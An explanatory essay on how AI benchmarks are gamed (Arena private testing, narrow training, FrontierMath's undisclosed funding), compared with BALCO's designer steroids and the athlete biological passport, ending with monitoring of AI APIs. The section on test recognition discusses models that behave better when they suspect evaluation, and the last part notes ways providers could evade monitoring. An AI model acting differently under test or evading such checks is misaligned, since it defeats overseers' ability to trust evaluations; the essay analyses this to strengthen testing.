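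Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April, now states openly that providers may test models anonymously before release. Arena marks the scores of models tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. It also keeps a public list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had requested after finding that 205 models had quietly stopped receiving votes while only 47 were listed as retired. Arena did not adopt their main proposal, and providers can still test several variants, get the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. Arena also still shares conversations from these tests to help providers improve their models.

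With its 27 variants, Meta was therefore optimising aggressively within the rules. It came closer to misconduct with Llama 4. The model that ranked near the top of Arena in April 2025 was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different one to the public. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, but many readers thought the score described the model they could download. To get a ranking for a model through early release on Arena, a provider must now confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release.

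### Training to a task without seeing its questions

Most discussion of unfair preparation concerns *contamination*, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data. But a developer can also prepare without contamination, by writing a million questions like the benchmark's and training on those. The score then misleads only people who treat skill at, say, school math questions in English as a sign of something broader, such as general reasoning or competence in Portuguese.

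To measure a version of this effect, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, replacing 0%, 30% or 70% of the usual training examples with data from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, the copies beat a Llama model of similar size 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The ArenaHard win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, which is close to the pattern expected from test-specific preparation. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed list of questions, so the experiment doesn't show the same gain in human votes. That objection is fair, although ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's. Arena users also repeat requests, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

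Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, ask how an evaluator could make narrow training unprofitable. They treat evaluation as a game in which the evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and award scores, the developer builds the model it expects to score best, and the evaluator runs the test. The evaluator wants models to do well on every task that matters to society, but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know others, for example from its private safety tests.

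If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator instead picks one task at random and keeps the possibilities secret, the developer's best strategy is to do well on average across the tasks it thinks might come up. These may include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, so secrecy lets the evaluator make more use of the developer's knowledge.

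Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society from this single-task test is at most 4*B* × *d*. Here *B* is the largest difference between any two models on any one task, and *d* measures how far the developer's guess about the test is from the tasks that matter, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Because the loss can never exceed *B* anyway, this limit is useful only when *d* is below a quarter.

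Secrecy also protects less as the evaluator reveals more tasks. If the evaluator reveals *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, out of *N* possible tasks, the bound becomes 4*B* × *kt* ÷ (*kt* + *N*), assuming the developer's initial guess was right. With 400 possible tasks, the bound guarantees nothing once the evaluator has revealed about 133, which takes 133 rounds at one task a round but only 17 at eight. Revealing fewer tasks makes scores noisier, because each score is based on fewer tasks. Noise helps a provider that can test many variants and publish the best score, so random tests would work badly alongside unlimited private attempts.

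The proposed remedy is to keep adding tasks in areas the test has neglected, using user complaints and audits to find them. Truong and colleagues simulated this using 48 models' answers to 13,542 questions. They reduced the data to eight underlying skills, with the evaluator aware of only four. The mismatch between training and social value kept growing without new tasks, but rose and then shrank when tasks were added. The worst combination was to publish every task and rarely update the test, which they say is how many benchmarks work by default.

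### Private questions, public design

The argument for private tests is that a developer can't train on questions it has never had. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early check of GPT-4 on programming problems from the website Codeforces. The model solved all ten older problems and none of the ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the old ones. The risk of a leak is greater than in exams for people, because testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to its developer's servers, where the developer could log it. Scale tried to limit this risk on SEAL by excluding models whose developers might already have seen the questions.

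But if outsiders cannot see the questions, they cannot tell whether the questions are any good or favour a client. The Stanford-led group therefore proposes that evaluators keep a benchmark's *content* private but publish its *design*. The content includes the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The group bases this approach on the SAT, the American university admission test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology similarly tests face-recognition software on images that vendors never receive, then publishes detailed results.

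This would make a test harder to game and its scores easier to understand, but it would not fix either of Bansal and Maini's problems. A data company could publish an excellent description of its test and still write private questions that suit its customers, or have the answers graded by the people who wrote the customers' training data. Someone independent would also have to inspect the content, and the evaluator would have to disclose who paid for the test and who had seen it.

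FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch did not disclose the funding until 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. The conflict of interest and late disclosure don't make the score fraudulent, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement.

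As a safeguard, Epoch withheld the solutions to about 50 problems so that it could compare a model's score on those with its score on the rest. With so few problems, the comparison can detect only heavy preparation. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between those 50 and the other 250 or so. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, but this doesn't settle whether preparation raised OpenAI's announced score either, because that score came from a different version with more computing power.

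People who design tests can also take their knowledge elsewhere. In April 2025 three former Epoch researchers, including Tamay Besiroglu, who had helped lead FrontierMath, founded Mechanize. It sells AI developers *training environments*, which are simulated, automatically scored tasks on which models practise. Nothing suggests that the founders took any questions with them, and experience in writing hard, checkable tasks obviously qualifies them for the job. But a private test of the kind Truong and colleagues recommend works only while developers are unsure what the evaluator might ask, and a former evaluator can guess much better than most people. A confidentiality agreement that covers the questions can hardly stop former evaluators from using their sense of what makes a good question.

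## How did drugs designed to beat the test get past it, and how were they found?

A drug seller who knows which substances a laboratory tests for can offer athletes a different one. The best-documented example is BALCO, the Bay Area Laboratory Co-Operative, a company in Burlingame, California, that arranged blood tests and also supplied steroids to elite athletes. Some of its clients used a steroid that no accredited laboratory could detect until 2003, when a coach sent a used syringe to the authorities.

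### Why a targeted test misses a new drug

Laboratories identify most steroids by mass spectrometry. The instrument gives the molecules in a urine sample an electric charge, breaks them apart and measures the masses of the pieces, which analysts compare with a reference record for each known drug. In a *targeted test*, analysts set the instrument to select only molecules whose masses match those of drugs on their list. A steroid molecule weighs roughly 300 daltons, and a dalton is about the mass of a hydrogen atom. Thevis, Geyer and colleagues (2005), in *Screening for Synthetic Steroids in Human Urine by LC-ESI-MS/MS*, point out that a targeted test can miss a new steroid whose mass differs from that of a listed one by as little as one or two daltons.

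BALCO's steroid, tetrahydrogestrinone or THG, also broke down in the chemicals that laboratories used to test urine, according to testimony in the American Arbitration Association's *United States Anti-Doping Agency v. Michelle Collins* (2004). It left about 25 small peaks on an analyst's chart, which didn't look like a steroid because steroids normally produce a single sharp peak.

International athletics banned the listed steroids and related compounds, so THG was already forbidden before anyone in anti-doping had heard of it. The tests didn't cover it, because a targeted test can't detect a drug that no one has identified yet.

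### Norbolethone, THG and madol

The first of these drugs to be detected was norbolethone, a steroid tested in clinical trials in the 1960s but never marketed. In 2002 an analyst in Don Catlin's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) noticed its peak in an athlete's sample. The review *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens* explains that Catlin's team could identify the drug because chemists had recorded its signature in the 1960s. A completely new steroid would have had no such record.

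BALCO's president, Victor Conte, apparently got advance warning of a new test. *The Balco Indictments and How They Relate to the Track and Field* (2004), from the running site LetsRun.com, covers a federal search-warrant affidavit that describes a 2002 email in which Conte told a coach that someone "on the inside" had tipped him off. The email's connection to norbolethone is an assumption in the affidavit, and Conte may have exaggerated his contacts. LetsRun.com suggests that he later switched his clients to THG.

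On 5 June 2003 an anonymous caller told the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) that Conte was distributing an undetectable steroid. The syringe arrived the next day, and USADA sent part of its contents to UCLA. In the week of 16 June, Catlin's laboratory found an unknown steroid in it. By mid-July the chemists had worked out its structure. The Daily Bruin (2003) reported that they then made the substance and found that it matched the contents of the syringe. USADA also asked a chemist at the University of Minnesota to check the structure independently, and a research centre in Texas to give THG to primates, which helped show what it would look like in urine.

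They did all this in secret, even from most of Catlin's own staff. If the news had got out, athletes would have stopped taking THG before a test existed. Instead, they went to the US championships on 19–21 June with no reason to think the drug had become risky. USADA later had 350 samples from those championships retested, along with 100 from out-of-competition tests, according to the Taipei Times (2003). On 23 September UCLA reported that five athletes had tested positive for THG, in samples that had passed the old tests. USADA and UCLA did not give the method and reference material to other accredited laboratories until late October.

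Retests elsewhere found few additional users. Vignal (2003), in *Two positive THG tests from Paris*, reported two positive A samples among 402 from that summer's athletics world championships. When the laboratory had processed 90% of the samples, The Independent's *Drugs in sport* reported that the athletes flagged so far had either already tested positive or belonged to a group linked to BALCO. Rowing's federation retested every sample from its 2003 world championships and found no THG, according to World Rowing's *A clean start to 2004* (2011). Probably only a fairly small group used THG, though a retest can only find athletes who still had it in their bodies when the sample was taken.

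Five athletes, including the British sprinter Dwain Chambers, received bans of two to four years for THG positives. Documents and witnesses led to bans for five more who had no positive steroid test. One was the sprinter Michelle Collins, whose arbitrators relied on her emails with Conte and on large swings in her results across many tests, each of which she had passed. They suspended her for eight years, later reduced to four. In another case, *United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) v. G* (2005), a Court of Arbitration for Sport panel imposed a two-year ban because it believed a training partner who testified that the athlete had admitted using THG. Conte pleaded guilty to several charges and received four months in prison and four months of home confinement.

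Madol, the third steroid, became public in 2005. Customs officials had seized suspicious bottles at the US-Canada border, and an anonymous email then alerted WADA, as Henry Nicholls reported in Chemistry World. *Another designer steroid* (Sekera, Ahrens and colleagues, 2005) reports that UCLA identified the same drug in an oily product that supposedly contained a steroid that routine tests did not cover. WADA's science director, Olivier Rabin, thought existing tests would probably have caught madol anyway, because it shared a distinctive chemical feature with known steroids. Laboratories looked for that feature in stored samples from several sports and found nothing. Rabin took this as a sign that the testers were ahead. They may have been, but researchers had not yet worked out how the body breaks madol down.

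### BALCO as a customer for drug tests

Conte told the Los Angeles Times (*Conte’s cost move imperils Bonds’ case*) that he had also paid Quest Diagnostics, a large commercial laboratory, to test hundreds of samples so he could make sure his steroids stayed undetectable. Because he said the samples were for research, Quest offered him $50 off each one if he gave up the usual record of who had handled it. He estimated that he saved more than $15,000, which implies more than 300 samples.

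Court papers support the outline of this account. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellant* (2009), from a baseball player's perjury case, describes a ledger in which BALCO's director of operations numbered urine samples before sending them to Quest. In the Collins case, the arbitrators found that she and BALCO had repeatedly arranged for independent laboratories to test her blood and urine. Neither explained why, but the arbitrators thought she might have wanted to be sure her levels would not count as doping.

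That explanation fits another BALCO product, a testosterone cream. Laboratories looked for testosterone doping by measuring the ratio of testosterone to a related hormone, epitestosterone, and treated a ratio above 6 to 1 as suspicious. BALCO's cream contained both hormones to keep the ratio down, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Individuals Charged in Bay Area with Money Laundering* (2004). A client using a drug that laboratories look for needs regular checks more than one using a drug they have never seen.

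Nothing in these documents indicates that Quest knew what Conte was doing. It sold him an ordinary test, which he made part of an evasion service. The missing handling records later helped BALCO's clients too. In the perjury case, the trial court excluded Quest's results because the trainer who had delivered the samples refused to testify and prosecutors had no other admissible way to show whose samples they were.

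### Why more tests would not have helped

USADA ran 4,728 domestic tests in 2001, according to its *2004 Annual Report*, and by late 2003 it was already running nearly 6,500 a year. Between 20 March and 30 June 2003, which included the US championships, it completed 1,546 tests at 80 competitions. It reported four findings for anabolic drugs among US athletes that quarter, none for THG.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that each test has a 20% chance of catching someone who uses a listed drug, and that the tests are independent. The chance of escaping ten tests is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so ten tests catch 89% of these users. Now suppose that 30% of dopers use an unlisted drug, which the tests never catch. The share of all dopers caught after *n* tests is

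0.7 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ),

which cannot pass 70% however large *n* is.

| Tests per athlete | Caught if all use listed drugs | Caught if 30% use an unlisted drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 47% |
| 10 | 89% | 62% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |

Going from ten tests to twenty doubles the cost and catches another 7% of dopers. Keeping ten tests each and adding the unlisted drug to the list would catch another 27%.

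Extra testing could even lower the share of dopers caught, because it gives them a reason to switch to the unlisted drug. If the move to twenty tests pushed the share using that drug from 30% to 40%, the tests would catch 59% of dopers, fewer than before the move. Above about 37%, the switching would outweigh the benefit of the extra tests. The calculation also assumes that tests are independent, which is generous because an athlete who knows how to time a listed drug may escape repeatedly.

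THG was added to the list because of the syringe, not because of routine testing. The caller was the track coach Trevor Graham, whom the US Olympic Committee later barred from its training sites. It was lucky that he called and that he sent something a chemist could analyse. USADA took the tip as evidence that people in sport trusted the agency, but a coach may also report a drug to remove a rival's advantage.

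The authorities might have found THG in autumn 2003 even without the syringe. Tax investigators had been watching BALCO since August 2002. Swimming World, summarising the affidavit, says their inquiry began with earlier tips that Conte was selling steroids, while the Department of Justice emphasises his suspicious cash transactions. Agents searched BALCO on 3 September 2003 and seized samples of THG. Without the syringe, though, the laboratory work would have started three months later, after the raid had alerted BALCO's clients.

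### Looking for drugs that are not on the list

After THG, laboratories put more effort into *untargeted* analysis, which looks for signs of a drug without specifying exactly which one. Thevis and colleagues in Cologne developed an early version. Related steroids share a chemical core and tend to leave some of the same fragments when they break up, so the researchers set the instrument to report any molecule that produced one of those fragments, whatever its total mass. They added four steroids to clean urine and got a distinct signal from each.

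This method widens the search, but only within known families of drugs. It could miss a drug with a different core, or one present in much smaller amounts than the researchers added. The experiment also used spiked urine, so it did not show how many real users the method would catch.

Signals are also hard to interpret once they are detected. Even the clean urine in Cologne produced two natural signals that the researchers couldn't identify. Catlin's laboratory kept a binder of several dozen unexplained peaks, any of which might have been a new steroid, a herbal remedy or a rare prescription drug. Thevis and colleagues warn that confirming the structure of a suspicious compound takes "enormous effort", as it had with THG. Accredited laboratories must now report new substances, which lets them share some of this work.

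Another approach is to test for a drug's effect. Steroids such as testosterone work by activating a protein called the androgen receptor, and scientists can use yeast cells to test whether a substance activates it. The review of these tests reports that one confirmed THG as a potent steroid, and that researchers later detected THG in urine by combining such a test with mass spectrometry. Testing for the effect is useful because, as the review notes, chemists could make an almost limitless number of steroids that aren't on WADA's list. But natural testosterone activates the receptor too, so a reaction alone doesn't prove doping. The method also misses drugs that work in other ways, such as erythropoietin (EPO), which BALCO also sold and which raises the number of red blood cells.

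### Fixed tests, hidden tests and insiders in AI

A developer preparing for a fixed AI benchmark has an advantage over Conte because it can run the test as often as it likes and adjust the model until the score is good enough. New, hidden questions remove much of that advantage.

They don't remove the 70% ceiling, though. An evaluator who writes new chemistry questions every week still learns nothing about whether a model will secretly weaken the security settings on a computer it was asked to maintain. Evaluators need to hide their questions to counter rehearsal and also add new kinds of question to improve coverage. The AI counterpart of untargeted analysis is to give testers time to look for any strange behaviour, without a list. They will probably run into Catlin's binder problem, since somebody then has to find out which oddities matter.

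Employees of an AI developer can know things that outside tests are unlikely to reveal. They may know that colleagues built a training set to imitate a particular benchmark, or that the model sent to an evaluator differs from the one customers will get. UCLA had the syringe, so it did not have to rely on Graham's tip alone. This suggests that an evaluator would learn much more from the training set, or a saved copy of the model, than from an allegation.

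But Graham could mail his evidence. An employee of an AI company who sent out a model would be giving away one of the company's most valuable secrets, and could expect to be dismissed or sued. Tips will therefore be more useful if evaluators have the right to inspect the evidence inside the company. Otherwise, an honest employee may tell them where to look, but they may be unable to check.

### When a model recognises the test

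Athletes who know when a test is coming can stop taking a drug early enough for their bodies to clear it. Sports bodies counter this with no-notice testing. USADA's *United States Anti-Doping Agency Protocol for Olympic Movement Testing* reserved the right to test any athlete "with or without cause or explanation". Athletes had to file their whereabouts, so officers could turn up unannounced at a home or training site. No-notice testing helps catch athletes who have not yet cleared a listed drug, but it could not detect THG until laboratories had a test for it.

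AI evaluators face a harder version of the timing problem, because a model may recognise a test while taking it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a recent model often considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

Suspecting a test is different from cheating on it. If a model suspects tests everywhere, including in ordinary use, and behaves well whenever it does, it will behave well in ordinary use too. The dangerous model can tell tests from ordinary use and behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it.

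Suppose such a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it has a 90% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, then each test has a 2% chance of exposing it. Ten tests would expose it 18% of the time and a hundred would expose it 87% of the time, so more testing helps. But if the model always recognises a certain style of test, even a million tests in that style will find nothing, just as repeated testing won't catch an athlete on an unlisted drug.

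An athlete who opens the door to a testing officer knows it is a test, but can't get the steroid out of their urine before giving a sample. A model can change its behaviour as soon as it recognises a test, so surprise alone isn't enough. Evaluators have to build tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work, or check the ordinary work itself.

Checking a model's ordinary work is closer to a no-notice doping test. The developer records what the model does for its users, and reviewers later check a random sample, when the model can no longer change what it did. Unlike a test before release, this monitoring requires users to accept that someone may read their conversations, and it can find misbehaviour only after it has happened.

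## Can a record kept over time reveal what a single test misses?

A *biological passport* records one athlete's blood or urine values over time, and anti-doping officials search it for changes that doping would explain. It measures a drug's effect on the body, so it can work even when no laboratory has a test for the drug. In practice it detects heavy blood doping well but often misses small doses. Researchers have started to keep comparable records of AI models. These can show that a model has changed, but usually not how, or whether the change matters.

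### From one limit for everyone to one for each athlete

Cycling first tried a single limit on haematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells, which EPO raises. From March 1997, the International Cycling Union (UCI) barred men with a haematocrit above 50% from starting a race. Saugy and Leuenberger, two scientists who worked on blood testing in Lausanne, explain in their history *Antidoping* (2020) that EPO could lift a rider with a natural haematocrit of 44% above 55%. Under the new rule, he could still dope up to 50%, while a few riders whose levels were naturally above 50% needed a medical certificate to race.

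Teams soon adapted to the limit. In 1998 the testers found a blood analyser like their own in a team's hotel, and team doctors told them that all the major teams had bought one to make sure their readings agreed with the official ones. A team could use the machine for that honest purpose, or to work out how much EPO it could use without exceeding the limit. Skiing had a similar limit, and some skiers evaded it by diluting their blood. Six Finns tested positive for the diluting agent at the 2001 world championships.

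By then scientists in Australia and Lausanne were working towards a different approach that used each athlete's earlier readings to set the limit for the next one. The UCI started a passport programme in 2008, and WADA's guidelines for all sports came into force in January 2010.

### What goes into the passport

The International Testing Agency's guide *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026) describes three modules. The blood module screens for EPO and transfusions. The steroid module uses urine and blood, and can also reveal a swapped sample, since another person's urine will usually have a different steroid profile. The third module, which WADA introduced in 2023, screens for growth hormone.

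One steroid marker is the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, which BALCO's cream kept low. An athlete whose ratio is normally 1 could let it rise to 4 without reaching the old fixed limit of 6, but the rise would stand out in a record of the athlete's past tests.

The blood module has two primary markers. One is the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen. The other is the *OFF-score*, which combines haemoglobin with the percentage of red cells that are reticulocytes, or newly made cells:

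OFF-score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage).

EPO makes the body produce new red cells, so reticulocytes rise and the score falls. When the athlete stops, the extra red cells remain for weeks and the body cuts its own production. Haemoglobin is then high and reticulocytes are low, which pushes the score up. A transfusion has a similar effect, because it adds mature cells and the body responds by making fewer new ones. Some invented readings show the size of the swing:

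| | Haemoglobin (g/L) | Reticulocytes | OFF-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before doping | 145 | 1.0% | 85 |
| During a course of EPO | 150 | 2.0% | 65 |
| After stopping | 160 | 0.4% | 122 |

The score is therefore most useful against athletes who stop taking EPO before a race so that a urine test won't find it. *Biological passport parameters* (Zorzoli, 2011), an account by a UCI doctor, reports that cyclists had been doing this.

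### How the model sets an athlete's range

WADA's software uses an *adaptive model*, which starts with what is normal in the population and gives more weight to the athlete's own readings as they accumulate. A simplified version shows how. Suppose that haemoglobin averages 150 g/L across athletes, that athletes differ from one another with a standard deviation of 10, and that a single athlete's readings vary with a standard deviation of 5. Before the first test, the range that should contain 99% of clean readings is

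150 ± 2.58 × √(10² + 5²), or about 121 to 179.

Four readings from one athlete then average 140. The model estimates the athlete's usual level by weighting the population mean and the four readings by their precision:

(150/10² + 4 × 140/5²) ÷ (1/10² + 4/5²) = 140.6.

The variance of that estimate is 1 ÷ (1/10² + 4/5²), or 5.9. The range for the fifth reading has to allow for this uncertainty as well as for the athlete's normal variation, so it is

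140.6 ± 2.58 × √(5.9 + 5²), or about 126 to 155.

If the fifth reading is 158, the software flags it. Under the population range, 158 would look entirely ordinary.

| Earlier readings, averaging 140 | 99% range for the next reading |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 121–179 |
| 1 | 125–159 |
| 2 | 126–157 |
| 4 | 126–155 |
| 10 | 127–154 |

Most of the narrowing comes from the first two or three readings. Even with unlimited readings, the range would shrink only to about 127–153, because this athlete's clean readings vary that much. A careful doper can dope and still keep their readings within that range.

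The method also depends on the athlete being clean during the early tests. If the athlete was already doping during the first four tests and the results averaged 152, the range for the fifth would be about 138–166, and a result of 158 would pass.

The real model also adjusts for factors such as sex, age, altitude and type of sport, according to *Athlete biological passport*, a 2024 review of the statistics. The software checks whether the last two to five readings form an unlikely sequence, even if each one is acceptable. *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* puts the limit for such sequences at 99.9%.

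### Why a flag is not a verdict

A 99% range wrongly flags one clean reading in a hundred. Over 10 independent readings, the chance that a clean athlete gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Over 20 readings, it is about 18%. The second marker further raises the chance of a false alarm.

Suppose officials test 1,000 athletes ten times each, 100 of the athletes dope, and the software flags half of the dopers at least once. It flags 50 dopers and about 86 clean athletes, so most of the flagged athletes are innocent.

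WADA's *2027 International Standard for Results Management* describes a reading outside the range as having at most a 1 in 100 chance of being due to normal variation. In fact, the 1 in 100 is the chance that a clean athlete would produce such a reading, which is a different quantity. The 2024 review goes further and equates a probability of 99.8% or more with practically proven doping. Judging whether an athlete doped also requires knowing how well doping or illness would explain the readings, and how common doping and illness are.

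Under the 2027 standard, an Athlete Passport Management Unit sends a flagged passport to one expert, normally within seven days. The expert doesn't know the athlete's name but can ask for details such as the competition schedule, training and declared medication. The expert weighs doping against normal and medical explanations, then chooses one of four opinions: normal, suspicious, likely doping or likely medical condition.

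If the opinion is "likely doping", two more experts review the same data without seeing the first review. All three must agree before the case can proceed. They then write a joint report. The athlete receives it and can offer an explanation, and the experts reconsider. If all three still agree, the organisation in charge of the passport must charge the athlete, who can contest the charge at a hearing.

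Requiring all three experts to agree protects clean athletes, but less than it would if their errors were independent. In that case, if each expert wrongly chose "likely doping" for 5% of clean flagged passports, all three would be wrong about one such passport in 8,000. But they read the same numbers and may share assumptions about what doping looks like, so they will tend to misjudge the same passports.

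Two rules also favour the prosecution. The experts' first comments can never be used in legal proceedings, so an athlete can't cite an expert's early doubts. Zorzoli wrote in 2011 that experts should work out a doping scenario that fits the readings, but the 2027 standard doesn't require a specific one, partly because doping "is not always logical". That is true, but without a scenario the athlete has a vaguer accusation to rebut.

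The anti-doping organisation bears a heavier burden of proof in a passport case than in an ordinary drug case. After a positive test, the athlete is responsible for whatever was in the sample. In a passport case, Saugy and Leuenberger explain, the organisation has to prove that doping caused the abnormal values.

*Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* argues the athlete's side of one disputed case. Across the medallist's 43 valid samples, two haemoglobin readings and two reticulocyte readings fell outside his individual ranges, but none fell outside the population range. One of the haemoglobin outliers was caused by a legal blood donation. A clean athlete with 43 samples has about a 35% chance of at least one haemoglobin reading outside a 99% range, so the other haemoglobin outlier means little by itself. But experts are supposed to judge the whole pattern, and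 a doped athlete can easily stay inside the population range, which is why sport adopted passports.

Altitude is a common innocent explanation for unusual blood values, because thin air also makes the body produce more red cells. *Altitude and Erythropoietin*, a review of 43 studies, found that altitude changes the same blood markers as EPO, which makes doping harder for experts to identify. A broader review, *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, nevertheless judged the limits set for each athlete "rather robust".

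### Did it change cycling?

The best evidence that the passport had an effect comes from cyclists' reticulocytes. Zorzoli reports that about 10% of the UCI's samples from 2001 to 2007 had extreme values, below 0.4% or above 2.0%. The share fell to 2–3% after the passport began, even though the UCI had started taking more samples out of competition, when riders are more likely to dope. The most extreme values disappeared after 2008.

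An official of the body that ran the programme made this before-and-after comparison, which had no control group. A new test for a long-acting form of EPO arrived at about the same time and may have contributed. The main difficulty is that the passport punishes extreme values, so the decline could mean that riders stopped doping or that they switched to smaller doses. Either way, they probably gained less from doping than before.

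The passport produced few cases at first. By the end of 2010 the UCI had created more than 1,000 profiles and taken more than 15,000 blood samples. One or more experts considered most of the flagged profiles normal, and only a few dozen looked like possible blood doping. The UCI opened nine cases from passports. Four riders accepted national sanctions, and four other cases went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

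Those four riders argued that testers had broken the procedure, for instance by not making a rider sit for ten minutes before giving blood, and that altitude, dehydration, blood loss or a tooth extraction explained the readings. The court ruled against all four, in two cases reversing an acquittal, and accepted the passport as reliable indirect evidence of doping.

Officials also use the passport to decide whom to test. By 2011, more than 20 riders had tested positive for EPO or related drugs after the UCI used their profiles to select them for testing, over twice the number of passport cases. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport*, a 2022 review, counts more than 180 rule violations from the passport across all sports since its introduction, or roughly 14 a year.

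### Small doses

In real competition nobody knows how many dopers the passport misses, so researchers have doped volunteers. Ashenden, Gough and colleagues (2011), in *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO*, injected ten people with EPO twice a week for up to 12 weeks. The total haemoglobin in their bodies rose by 10%, about as much as two bags of transfused blood would add. The passport software flagged none of them while they were receiving the drug. With only ten people, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 26%.

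*Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* reports that a home-made version of the passport model caught 91% of EPO users, but that the rate might fall at lower doses.

Andersen, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *mRNA Biomarkers in Dried Blood Spots May Improve Detection*, studied small transfusions by randomly assigning 47 trained people to a transfusion group or a placebo group. Each person in the transfusion group gave 450 mL of blood and, four weeks later, got back about 130 mL of red cells, an amount the team had previously found was enough to improve time-trial performance. The table compares the passport's results in these people with those from the other experiments, including an earlier one on cyclists that Andersen and colleagues cite.

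| What the volunteers underwent | Method of detection | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EPO (cyclists) | Home-made passport model | 91% |
| Small EPO doses for up to 12 weeks | Passport software | 0% |
| Removal of 450 mL of blood | Passport software | 63% |
| Transfusion of 450–1,350 mL of blood | Passport software | 20% |
| Transfusion of 450–1,350 mL of blood | Blinded expert following the whole season | 80% |
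| Transfusion of about 130 mL of red cells | Passport software | 29% |

An unflagged passport is only weak evidence that an athlete did not have a small transfusion. If the passport flags 29% of athletes who had one and 1% of those who did not, an unflagged result multiplies the odds of a transfusion by 0.71 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.72.

The jump from 20% to 80% suggests that experts can recognise a suspicious pattern across a season even when no single value is extreme, as well as weed out false alarms. This is a good reason for WADA's rule that an expert may review a passport the software hasn't flagged, for example after signs of diluted blood or a tip about the athlete.

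Andersen and colleagues also tested a new marker, the activity of *ALAS2*, a gene that helps make haemoglobin. Used as a passport marker, it flagged 42% of samples taken after the small transfusion, but also 8% of samples from the placebo group. Two investigators who didn't know who was in which group correctly classified 22 of the 23 transfused people and 23 of the 24 others. But they saw each person's whole series of samples, including those taken after the blood donation, when *ALAS2* activity nearly tripled. The transfused group's average didn't change significantly after the transfusion, so the investigators may have been detecting mostly the donation. They also had far more samples than a testing officer is likely to collect from an athlete in ten weeks.

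### Tracking one AI service

A passport for AI could record repeated tests of one model service or follow a developer's successive releases. The first is closer to the passport used in sport. Companies that build on a model and regulators who have seen its test results expect the service to stay the same. But providers can change a model's parameters, the hidden instructions that accompany every request (the *system prompt*), or the hardware without changing the model's name. Three times in 2025, users of Grok on the social network X received a version with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on employees acting on their own and the third on a faulty update.

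*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest equivalent to a passport for such services. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. The researchers sent each service the letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded these logarithms. The values fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, as an athlete's haemoglobin does, so the researchers averaged them over 24 hourly readings and compared the averages with those from the next 24.

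The first test of the method used 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.92 at telling altered copies from originals, compared with 0.88 for a set of algebra questions and 0.67 for a comparison of longer answers. It could detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, using it to check a service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

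The researchers then monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months, collecting a combined 42.8 years of records, or about 375,000 hourly checks. A 99% limit like WADA's could have set off thousands of false alarms, so they flagged a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the service's own average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per service per year. All but three were in open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. None was in the 19 OpenAI services.

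Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 detected changes were real or how many others the method missed. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly. In sport, the experts could have asked for the laboratory's documents.

The method has trouble with small changes too. The researchers found that all three methods struggled to detect LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute and alters a model only slightly. A small change could still do harm, since a little training could be enough to make a model obey a secret password. A provider could also spread a larger change over several weeks, so that the model differs little from one day to the next. Or it could recognise the monitoring requests and answer them with the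 old model, though customers might notice inconsistencies elsewhere.

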